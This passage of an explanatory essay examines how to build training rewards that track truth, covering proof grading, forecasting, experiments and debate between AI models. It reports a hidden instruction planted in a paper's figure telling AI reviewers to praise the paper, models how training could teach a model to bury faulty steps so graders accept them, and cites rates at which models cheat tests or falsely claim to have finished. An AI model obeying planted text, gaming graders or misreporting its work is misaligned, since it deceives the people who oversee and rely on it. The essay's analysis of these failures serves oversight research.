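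No central body is checking the rest, so the work falls mostly to specialists who care about a given problem. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about the release, but the group says that its involvement doesn't validate the results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even the formalized results need people to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this. On 29 November Infobae still put the formalized share at 42% and the number of withdrawals at three.

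One prominent claim was confirmed indirectly. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes thin out. The manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger. It says that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones with negative real parts, has a real part of exactly 1/2. So when specialists confirmed Alpöge's Lean proof of the hypothesis in November, they also confirmed the weaker claim, but they learned nothing about whether OpenAI's own argument for it was valid.

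### Referees, models and final answers

An expert referee checks whether each step of a proof follows, filling in missing details from memory or on paper. In February OpenAI tried a model on ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by specialists, and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Experts still miss things, especially in long calculations. The gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went undetected through two months of checking by people looking for gaps.

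Referees can also reject valid proofs because they can't follow them. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one of the October papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. A journal can reasonably do that, but if the same decision were used as a training reward, an unreadable valid proof would get the same score as an invalid one. The model would learn to write clearly, which is useful, but a clear argument can still be wrong.

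Alternatively, the developer can ask a second language model to judge the attempted proof, which is cheap enough to do thousands of times a day. Lee tried this on one of the high-profile October results, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, called the result "a serious hallucination". The verdict alone is not enough to tell whether the model had found an error or was only reacting to an improbable claim.

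Things unrelated to the mathematics can also influence model graders. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper in which one figure contained a hidden instruction, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, for any language model reviewing the paper to give it a good review. The publisher has retracted the paper. A model in training could learn to do something similar without planning to deceive, because if a certain phrase happens to raise the grader's scores, training makes the phrase more common.

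Comparing the model's final answer with a known one makes it possible to grade without judging the argument, but a bad argument can still pass if its answer is correct. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4. The method also works only where there is an answer to compare. A task to prove a stated theorem already gives the conclusion, and an open problem has no known answer. Many of the October problems asked for general proofs of that kind.

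### What share of the accepted proofs is valid

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are valid, and a grader accepts 95% of the valid ones and 5% of the invalid ones. It accepts 190 valid proofs and 40 invalid ones. So about 83% of the accepted proofs are valid, and roughly one in six is wrong, even though the grader judges 95% of all proofs correctly. The general formula is

share valid = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f),

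where b is the share of valid proofs among those submitted (the base rate), s is the grader's acceptance rate for valid proofs and f is its acceptance rate for invalid ones.

The result depends heavily on b. If only 50 of the 1,000 proofs are valid, the grader accepts about 47 valid proofs and about 47 invalid ones, so an accepted proof is as likely to be wrong as right. This is a concern for open problems, where most attempts fail. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the October manuscripts because OpenAI hasn't published the failures among the roughly 4,000 problems. Sutherland thinks OpenAI should publish them.

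So far f has been a fixed number, but training can raise it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI systems do safety research under human review, optimising the work for reviewers' approval concentrates its errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite Feldman and Karbasi (2025) for an example of current models producing compelling but false proofs.

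Suppose the grader accepts 60% of invalid proofs that bury the faulty step in a long, routine-looking calculation, and 5% of other invalid proofs. At first hardly any proofs have a buried fault, but those tend to score well, so training makes them more common, until they make up 218 of the 800 invalid proofs. The grader now accepts about 131 of those and 29 of the rest, for a total of 160, or 20% of the invalid proofs. It still accepts 190 valid proofs, so only about 54% of the proofs it accepts are now valid. The acceptance rate has risen from 23% to 35%, so a developer who watches only the reward will think her model is getting better at mathematics.

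Whether it pays to bury a fault depends on how hard the problem is. If an honest attempt has probability p of producing a valid proof, its expected reward is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

A buried fault earns 0.6 on average. Honest work earns the same when p is about 0.61, so it earns more than a buried fault on problems the model usually solves, and less on problems it usually can't. These rates are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues report a similar pattern in current systems, which seem to behave worse on harder tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples.

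Adding a second grader helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the original rates, two independent graders would both accept about 180 of the 200 valid proofs and only 2 of the 800 invalid ones, so 99% of the accepted proofs would be valid. But if both graders overlook buried faults, requiring them to agree won't filter out proofs with those faults. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data to make correlated mistakes, so two copies of one model are a poor choice of graders.

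### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids the grading of prose. Its problems have definite answers, such as a large number, and a program compares the model's answer with the key. In June 2026 Epoch published a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. (It is a coincidence that this is also the formalized share of OpenAI's results.)

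A problem can be faulty because its entry in the key is wrong or for other reasons, such as wording that leaves out a condition, so that the key gives the answer to a slightly different question from the one the model sees. Corrections can therefore raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a model matches the key on 45 of 100 problems. If the maintainers delete 10 faulty problems that were counted as misses, its score rises to 45 out of 90, or 50%, although it has solved nothing new. If they instead correct 5 wrong entries that the model had matched, its score falls to 40%.

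As models improve, a disagreement with the answer key becomes more likely to reflect an error in the key. Take 1,000 questions with a key that is wrong on 100 of them, and assume that the model's mistakes are independent of the key's and that the two never give the same wrong answer. A weak model that answers 10% of the questions correctly will disagree with the key 910 times and be right in only 10 of those cases. A strong model that answers 95% correctly will disagree 145 times and be right in 95 of them. A developer can therefore find errors in the key by asking experts to recheck the questions where a strong model disagrees with it. She can't simply replace the key's answers with the model's, because the model is wrong in the other 50 cases.

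In training, wrong entries in the answer key have the same effect as an evaluator's mistakes, so a tempting error that several authors share does more harm than isolated slips. Because the comparison program applies the key perfectly, its verdicts look precise even though the entries may be wrong.

### Expensive to check, or out of reach

A defender of prose proofs could reply that the only obstacle is effort, since someone can in principle write out every missing step of a valid proof and give the result to a proof checker. The effort required is falling quickly. Claude's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and OpenAI needed 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it will add formal proofs to the October collection as it obtains them.

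Some unformalized results may be easy to check even by hand. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372, and a counterexample can be very short. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted a conjecture of Euler's, that a fifth power is never the sum of four others, with one line:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm it. (Other counterexamples are complicated objects, and it may take a long argument to show that they have the required properties.)

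The defence is weaker for long general proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that became public on the same day in November. Proof checkers confirmed Alpöge's within a day. The other, by Alessandro Maria Masullo, is a 900-page prose draft written without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and mathematicians are still working through it.

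On 26 October, OpenAI similarly announced that a model had put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. That would solve the first part of another million-dollar problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists spent two weeks assessing the claim and said they were satisfied. They had checked that a Lean formalization of about a million lines corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof.

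The argument continued after their verdict. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, denies that the work solves half of the prize problem and calls the assessments of some accompanying material highly incomplete. The critic mainly disputes the significance of OpenAI's theorems, so checking the steps of the proofs more carefully wouldn't settle the disagreement.

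Checking a prose proof can also take much longer than producing it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average October result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long. If the average is 50 pages and a referee checks 5 pages a day, both generous assumptions, each paper takes 10 working days to check. All 722 would take one person about 33 years, and a few hundred mathematicians could share that work. But to train a model, a developer may need verdicts on a million attempts, which would take one person more than 45,000 years at the same speed.

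She doesn't need a referee for every attempt, though. She could let a model grade the proofs, pay 1 point for each accepted one, and send a random 1% of the accepted proofs to referees. If a referee finds a proof invalid, the developer replaces the 1 point with a penalty of −99. An invalid proof that the grader accepts then earns, on average,

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0,

while an accepted valid proof still earns 1. The referees' occasional verdicts would make the reward depend on validity for the other 99% as well. A drawback is that the penalties are rare and large, so the model needs many examples to learn from them.

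The scheme also requires referees who can find the faults. If they miss a buried fault half the time, an accepted proof that contains one receives an average reward of 0.5. Since the grader accepts 60% of such proofs, burying a fault has an expected reward of 0.3. This is again higher than the expected reward for an honest attempt, which is about 0.19 on a problem that the model solves one time in five. Five specialists might be unable to audit a proof like the 1,147-page one, in which case the developer would have to get it formalized or leave it out of the training.

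## Forecasts and experiments

For some empirical questions, a developer can get a reliable verdict by waiting. For example, a model can predict the winner of next spring's election, and the developer can reward it based on the result after the count. The reward then depends on the truth, even though no evaluator knew the truth when the model answered.

### How to score a probability

Forecasters are rarely certain of the answer to such a question, so they give probabilities. The most common way to score these is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (o − x)² over many questions. Here x is the probability the forecaster reported, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

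Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7. A forecaster who reports x can expect a penalty of

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x².

Reporting 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. More generally, if the event has probability p, the expected penalty is

(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when x equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and some natural-looking scores lack it. For example, if the penalty were the distance between x and o, the expected penalty here would be 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x, which is lowest when x is 1. A model trained on that score would learn to report 100% for an event that happens 70% of the time.

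The event has a ground truth that anyone can look up later, but the outcome alone doesn't establish whether the probability was right. A forecast of 0.7 may have been the best one available even if the event didn't happen, and 0.99 may have been reckless even if it did.

The best available probability also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.7, and about 70 of them happen. Her expected score is 0.21. Another forecaster knows enough to sort the same events into 50 with a 0.9 chance and 50 with a 0.5 chance, so his expected score is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Both are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their probabilities predict, but the second forecaster's probabilities give people more information.

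It takes many questions to find out which of two similar forecasters is better. Suppose that every event in a long series has a true probability of 0.70, and that one forecaster always says 0.70 while the other always says 0.75. The first should have the better Brier score, but only by 0.05² = 0.0025 a question. On a single question, the second forecaster does better by 0.0275 if the event happens and worse by 0.0725 if it doesn't. This difference has a standard deviation of about 0.046, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors only when

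2 × 0.046/√n = 0.0025,

which makes n roughly 1,340. (Showing only that 0.75 is too high takes about a quarter as many, because one can compare it directly with the share of events that happened.) The calculation assumes independent questions. Fifty questions about the same election provide much less information than fifty unrelated ones.

Training can still work, because the luck in each outcome acts like the random errors in the example of 1,000 yes/no questions. Over many outcomes, the Brier score rewards a model for giving probabilities close to the true ones, even though nobody ever observes the true probability of any event.

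### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. For each market question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in text and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier penalty.

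The events were all over before training began, but the model was supposed to have no information about their outcomes. Using past events saves months of waiting, but it makes leaks a serious danger, because a model can score well without forecasting anything if its input contains the outcome. The researchers therefore trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order. They tested it on 1,265 questions, each with a forecast date after the last training question had resolved. They also had another model, OpenAI's o3, look for headlines that revealed later events, and removed the affected questions.

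A subtler leak comes from choosing only questions that have already resolved. "Will this company be sold before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If a test set includes such questions as soon as they resolve, a model can raise its score by guessing yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed when they built the dataset.

The table shows how the forecasters did on the test questions. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

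| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes made a fairly small model forecast better than o1, a leading model of the time, but the people betting on Polymarket forecast much better than either. In a simulation that bet one share on each question, the trained model would have made $52 and o1 $39. A forecaster with a worse score than the market can still make money if its forecasts sometimes account for things the market has missed, though simulated bets don't move prices as real ones can.

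The researchers also found that a training algorithm can remove the incentive to forecast honestly that a proper scoring rule creates. The standard algorithm they tried first, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that events have a true probability of 0.9, and that the model forecasts 0.9 on one try and 1.0 on another. When the event happens, the forecast of 1.0 scores 0.01 higher. When it doesn't, the forecast of 1.0 scores 0.19 lower. Over ten such questions, the forecast of 1.0 gains about 0.09 and loses 0.19, so the honest forecast does better. But dividing by the standard deviation makes every gap the same size, and then the forecast of 1.0 does better because it scores higher nine times out of ten.

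Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the figure was 7.9%, but that model sometimes switched into Chinese mid-answer or produced gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for those faults.

Prediction markets provide a limited number of questions, most of them yes/no questions that a model can get right by luck. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write questions with short answers, usually a name or a place, from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. A second model discarded unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions. Without the step that removed giveaways, training made the model worse at forecasting,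 possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

Chandak and colleagues took the articles from fixed monthly archives, because a search engine can return pages that have since been updated. The model could consult only articles from at least a month before a question resolved. They trained it on events up to April 2025 and tested it on events from May to August. They report that the trained model, with 8 billion parameters, matched much larger commercial models.

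For each question, their model gave its best answer and the probability q that the answer was right. A version of the Brier score gives a reward of 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, and that reward is p². On hard questions, this gives the model little reason to look for better answers. Replacing an answer that has a 5% chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance raises the expected reward by only 0.0075. The researchers therefore added a point for each correct answer, which raises the gain to 0.0575. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still has no reason to misstate its confidence. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its calibration got worse.

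Even in this setting, the developer relies on fallible evaluators. A language model decides whether the forecast matches the recorded answer, for instance whether "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" refer to the same person. In manual checks, the model was right at least 95% of the time. The answer key comes from news reports, which can also be wrong.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several proper scoring rules as training rewards. On 965 test questions, every trained version had a lower Brier score than the original model. The version trained on the Brier score did best on that score, while the version trained on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, had the lowest calibration error. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past events to AI agents while hiding the outcomes and market prices, and tests 12 model configurations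 on 230 events. By the calculation above, 230 events would be too few to rank forecasters who differ by only a few percentage points.

Good forecasts of future events are stronger evidence of skill than good results on past events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that resolved questions may appear in models' pretraining data, and recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training. It also notes that one model trained on tens of thousands of news questions hasn't been tested with real money or in a tournament against experts. So there is stronger evidence that training on outcomes improves a model's forecasts than that such models can compete with the best human forecasters.

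### What an experiment can show

The drug claim is harder than a forecasting question because it is general. A forecasting question such as "Will fewer patients die in the treated group than in the other group by the end of this trial?" can be answered on a known date, but the claim "This drug lowers the share of patients who die" concerns everyone with the disease, most of whom are not in the trial. A good trial result supports the general claim but does not prove it, because something other than the drug could have caused the result.

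In 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon, then at the NASA Astrobiology Institute, and her team reported that a bacterium from a Californian lake could grow on arsenic instead of phosphorus and build arsenic into its DNA. Khedkar's *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists* recounts what followed. Critics pointed out that the growth medium contained some phosphate, and they questioned how the team had purified the DNA. Chemists added that DNA held together by arsenic would fall apart in water within a second. Other laboratories then tested the bacterium and found that it tolerated arsenic but still needed phosphorus and did not put arsenic into its DNA. The journal *Science* retracted the paper after almost 15 years, over its authors' objections.

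The phosphate caused systematic measurement error. Repeating the experiment with the same medium wouldn't have removed that error, just as weighing flour many times won't correct a scale that reads 2 grams too high.

The phosphate also allowed a rival explanation. The bacteria would grow in a medium with no added phosphorus whether they were living on arsenic or on traces of phosphate, so growth alone couldn't show which explanation was right. The later tests were informative because the two explanations predicted different results, including whether the DNA would contain arsenic. In a drug trial, doctors similarly give one group a dummy pill, in case patients do better merely because they expect to.

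Replication helps most when the second team doesn't share the first team's mistakes. A useless drug with a 5% chance of passing one trial by luck has a 0.25% chance of passing two independent trials. If both trials use the same faulty test to measure patients' health, it could pass both much more often.

Luck is a bigger problem for a developer whose model can propose thousands of hypotheses. If 1,000 of them are false and each has a 5% chance of passing its experiment, about 50 will pass. As with prose proofs, the share of accepted claims that are true depends on how many of the submitted claims were true. A second round of experiments would catch most of the false ones, but it would delay the reward. A developer who had rewarded the arsenic claim when it was published would have trained her model on a mistake.

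### A discovery by AI agents in virus DNA

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced a finding in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Agents running on Claude had searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, the search covered 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. An agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA segments next to one of these genes, each about 200 letters long, and a second gene that seemed to belong with them.

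Anthropic named the arrangement ART. It attracted attention because it resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that also contains rows of repeats and that scientists adapted for editing genes. But the statement "Claude discovered a new enzyme system" combines several claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that the repeats are in the genome of a virus called MarsHill. Other researchers published that genome in 2021, so anyone can easily check that the repeats exist.

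Human scientists ran the laboratory experiments needed to test whether the virus uses the repeats. Yoon and colleagues report that during infection the row of repeats is highly active and appears as separate units. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* describes these units as distinct short RNAs. It adds that the experiments don't establish whether the RNAs interact with the enzyme or what they do for the virus.

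The claim that would matter most to medicine has the least support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspects the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, replied in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results are interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing. No journal had peer-reviewed the work when that report appeared.

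A developer could reward a model in training today for finding the repeats, because a program can check whether it has found them. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on seven of its models. According to Infobae, the four most capable ones noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was pasted into the question. When the same DNA was in files and the models had analysis software, one model's success rate fell to 32%, partly because it often didn't read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. Rewarding a model for working out what the system does would require many more experiments.

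Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his unpublished doctoral research described the same system. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that either information about his work had reached the model in training or people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. He finds the second explanation more plausible, and says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. Anthropic says it didn't train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's material.

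The dispute over credit matters for how much the two reports support each other, but not for whether the repeats exist or what they do. If Mestre and the agents reached the same conclusion independently, each provides a check on the other, but if the model had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts, its agreement with him would confirm very little. Credit also matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model can find truths that no person has found.

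### Predicting experiments instead of running them

An experiment on an AI model can be much quicker than one on a virus, and a program can often record the result as a number. Researchers have therefore begun to train and test models on predicting such results. This gives developers questions that human experts answer badly but that have objective labels.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when a program fetched relevant papers for them. By May 2026, small models trained on this kind of question could match or beat frontier models, according to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). That study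 took its labels from public leaderboards, so any mistakes in the leaderboards may have carried over.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of experiments in nine settings. The experiments took over 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, or about 66 hours per record, so a good predictor could save a lot of money. The researchers gave language models knowledge from earlier experiments and asked them to rank new ones by how well they would turn out. They scored the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted ranking matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Knowledge from the same setting raised the correlation by 0.27. When the models chose which experiments to run over several rounds, with a fixed number of choices, that knowledge increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings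 increased it by 11.6%.

The May 2026 study suggests using such predictors as reward models for AI agents that do research. Such an agent would be rewarded for ideas that the predictor rates as likely to succeed, whether or not they do. If the predictor overrates ideas with fashionable names, the agent will learn to use fashionable names. The developer could run a random sample of the experiments and base the reward for those on the real results, much as referees could audit a sample of proofs. The study reports too few experiments so far to show how much its predictor helps people choose ideas.

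### Questions that never resolve

Sometimes no later event reveals the answer. If a patient takes a drug and is alive five years later, nobody can observe whether he would have died without it. Suppose that in a trial, 20 of 100 untreated patients die and 12 of 100 treated patients die. This suggests that the drug saved about eight people in the treated group, but it doesn't show which eight. A developer can reward a model for predicting the difference between the groups, but has no label for whether the drug saved a particular patient.

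The same difficulty affects forecasts that people use to make decisions. Suppose a hospital asks a model how patients would do under a new procedure and adopts the procedure only if the forecast is good. If the forecast is too gloomy, the hospital never tries the procedure, so nobody finds out that the model was wrong. Forecasts that are too hopeful do get tested, so training the model on the results will correct those mistakes but not the overly gloomy ones. Occasionally trying the procedure despite a bad forecast, where that is safe, would fix this.

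Other answers come too late to use in training. A developer can't wait until 2100 to learn the sea level that year, for example, but she can train a model on questions that resolve within months and hope that the skill carries over to longer periods. Chandak and colleagues report that their training made long-range forecasts more consistent with one another, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. For some questions, such as whether a dangerous plan would kill people, no one should wait to see the outcome.

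A forecast can also change the event it is about. Suppose a widely trusted model is asked whether a bank will fail. If it forecasts 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. If it forecasts 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both forecasts are accurate once made, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, so the reward favours the forecast that makes the bank likely to fail. We can observe whether the bank failed, but not whether it would have failed without a forecast, which is probably what people wanted to know. Training on past events avoids this problem because a forecast made after the event can't affect the outcome, but a forecast that people consult about the future still can.

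### How scientists find things out

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks researchers working on scalable oversight can learn from the history of science, where people have repeatedly come to agree on truths that nobody knew before. He asks what made that possible and how developers could imitate it in training.

Part of his answer is outcomes, since some ideas solve practical problems or correctly predict experiments and others don't. The AI counterpart is the training described in this section. Hubinger notes that outcomes reward people for making progress but not for telling anyone about it, and that many fields keep making progress without new experiments.

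He is more sceptical about peer review, which he compares to training a model against a grader or a debate judge. Peer review works in fields such as mathematics, where checking is relatively easy. Elsewhere it has encouraged researchers to search their data for whatever looks publishable, and many of their results have failed to replicate.

He gives more credit to people who care about a problem, work on it for a long time and share what they find even when they fail. To imitate this, a developer could let a model think about a question for a long time and then train it to reach the same conclusion quickly. The training signal contains no outside facts, so the method depends on long thought usually bringing the model closer to the truth.

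Hubinger also thinks developers have neglected markets. Inventors can raise money years before their ideas have been proven, because investors expect to profit later. A developer could similarly train one model to forecast the results of experiments and reward a second model for ideas that change those forecasts. If the second model's suggestion raised the forecast chance of success from 30% to 60%, the model could earn a reward at once. The developer would still need real outcomes to train the forecaster. Otherwise, the second model could learn to make arguments that change the forecasts whether or not they are right.

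A critic of this comparison asked how it would work for philosophy. No experiment will show whether Dummett or the realist is right about Goldbach's conjecture, so there is no outcome to reward or to settle a market. If Hubinger is also right to distrust peer review, the only option left is sincere work on the problem, which requires a model that already cares about the truth and is good at philosophy. The critic therefore worries that AI will speed up mathematics and programming, where developers have reliable rewards, more than work on AI safety, which involves more philosophical questions.

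Another participant in the discussion suggested that a small number of testable claims could keep the other methods tied to the truth. Without any, models rewarded for agreeing with one another could settle on a convenient but false account, which experiments might expose. He had not tested the idea, even on artificial data. It would help with philosophy only if the models' philosophical claims were connected to testable ones.

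## Debate before a judge who does not know the answer

Many questions have no proof that a program can check and no outcome that a developer can wait for. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for these questions in which two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each model sees the question and states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The models then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge, who is a person or a weaker model, picks a winner, and the winner's reward equals the loser's penalty. After training, the developer can ask a model for its opening answer without running the debate.

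The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical hypothesis, which could hold for only some questions and judges. Where it holds, the reward depends on the truth even though the judge doesn't know the answer, because the opponent can expose a flaw in a false answer and the judge only has to recognise the flaw once it is exposed.

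### Narrowing a long computation to one number

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose, in a small version, the question is how many primes there are below 1,024. The right answer is 172. The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check a thousand of them.

Alice, one of the debaters, says 173. Under the rules, she must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and her counts must add up to her total. She says there are 97 primes from 0 to 511, which is correct, and 76 from 512 to 1,023, which is one too many. Since her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong. Bob, her opponent, knows which one and points to it. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

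| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512–1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768–1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896–1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 960–1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 992–1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 992–1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000–1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000–1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000–1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten rounds, Alice must claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had given the correct total, 172, she could have given correct counts in every round, leaving Bob no false claim to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes below 10¹⁸ takes about 60 rounds.

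The judge still doesn't know how many primes there are. Alice's win is evidence for her total only if Bob would have found any mistake in it. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a single transcript shouldn't convince the judge unless the judge can assume that the unchallenged claims were correct.

### What a judge of limited means can settle

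To study the limits of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. H reads the question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob argues for no.

If only Alice speaks, she can win when

∃x H(q, x),

that is, when there is some statement x that makes H output yes. A formal proof of limited length is such a statement, with the proof checker as H. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply y:

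∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

With more turns the formula keeps alternating, ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ and so on. A forced win in chess has the same structure, since the player has a move such that, whatever her opponent does, she has another move, and so on until mate. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these questions, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

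*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for questions of this kind, the judge does not need to read the whole debate. The number of queries the judge needs to make to the transcript grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who always make the best move. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. In their only experiment, which was small, the judge was an image classifier that recognised handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels with 59.4% accuracy. Two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance. The right digit won 88.9% of the time. When the judge saw four pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy from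 48.2% to 85.2%.

The judge's remaining errors were systematic. Most of the lies that still succeeded involved the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest one couldn't show the judge the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew which half of the range contained the mistake. Suppose instead that the dispute is about a 600-digit number N, the product of two 300-digit primes. Alice says N is prime. Bob can run a fast test that proves she is wrong, but the test doesn't produce a factor, and no known method would find one in a practical amount of time.

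Alice splits the possible factors up to the square root of N into two halves and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which, so he has to guess. Getting down to a single number takes about 1,000 rounds of halving, and he has to guess right every time to reach a factor. He will almost certainly end up at a number that doesn't divide N, and the judge will confirm that Alice was right about it.

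Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Bob could try explaining his test to the judge, but then Alice can say that his explanation contains an error she can't find. Barnes thinks the judge could probably see through Alice here, because the explanation is fairly short. She is more worried about what happened when people who knew a lot of physics debated physics problems before judges who knew little. The dishonest side could pile up confusing claims, at least one of which had to be wrong, and the honest side couldn't say which. Barnes told Filan that her team hadn't shown this rigorously, but it left her pessimistic about relying on debate alone.

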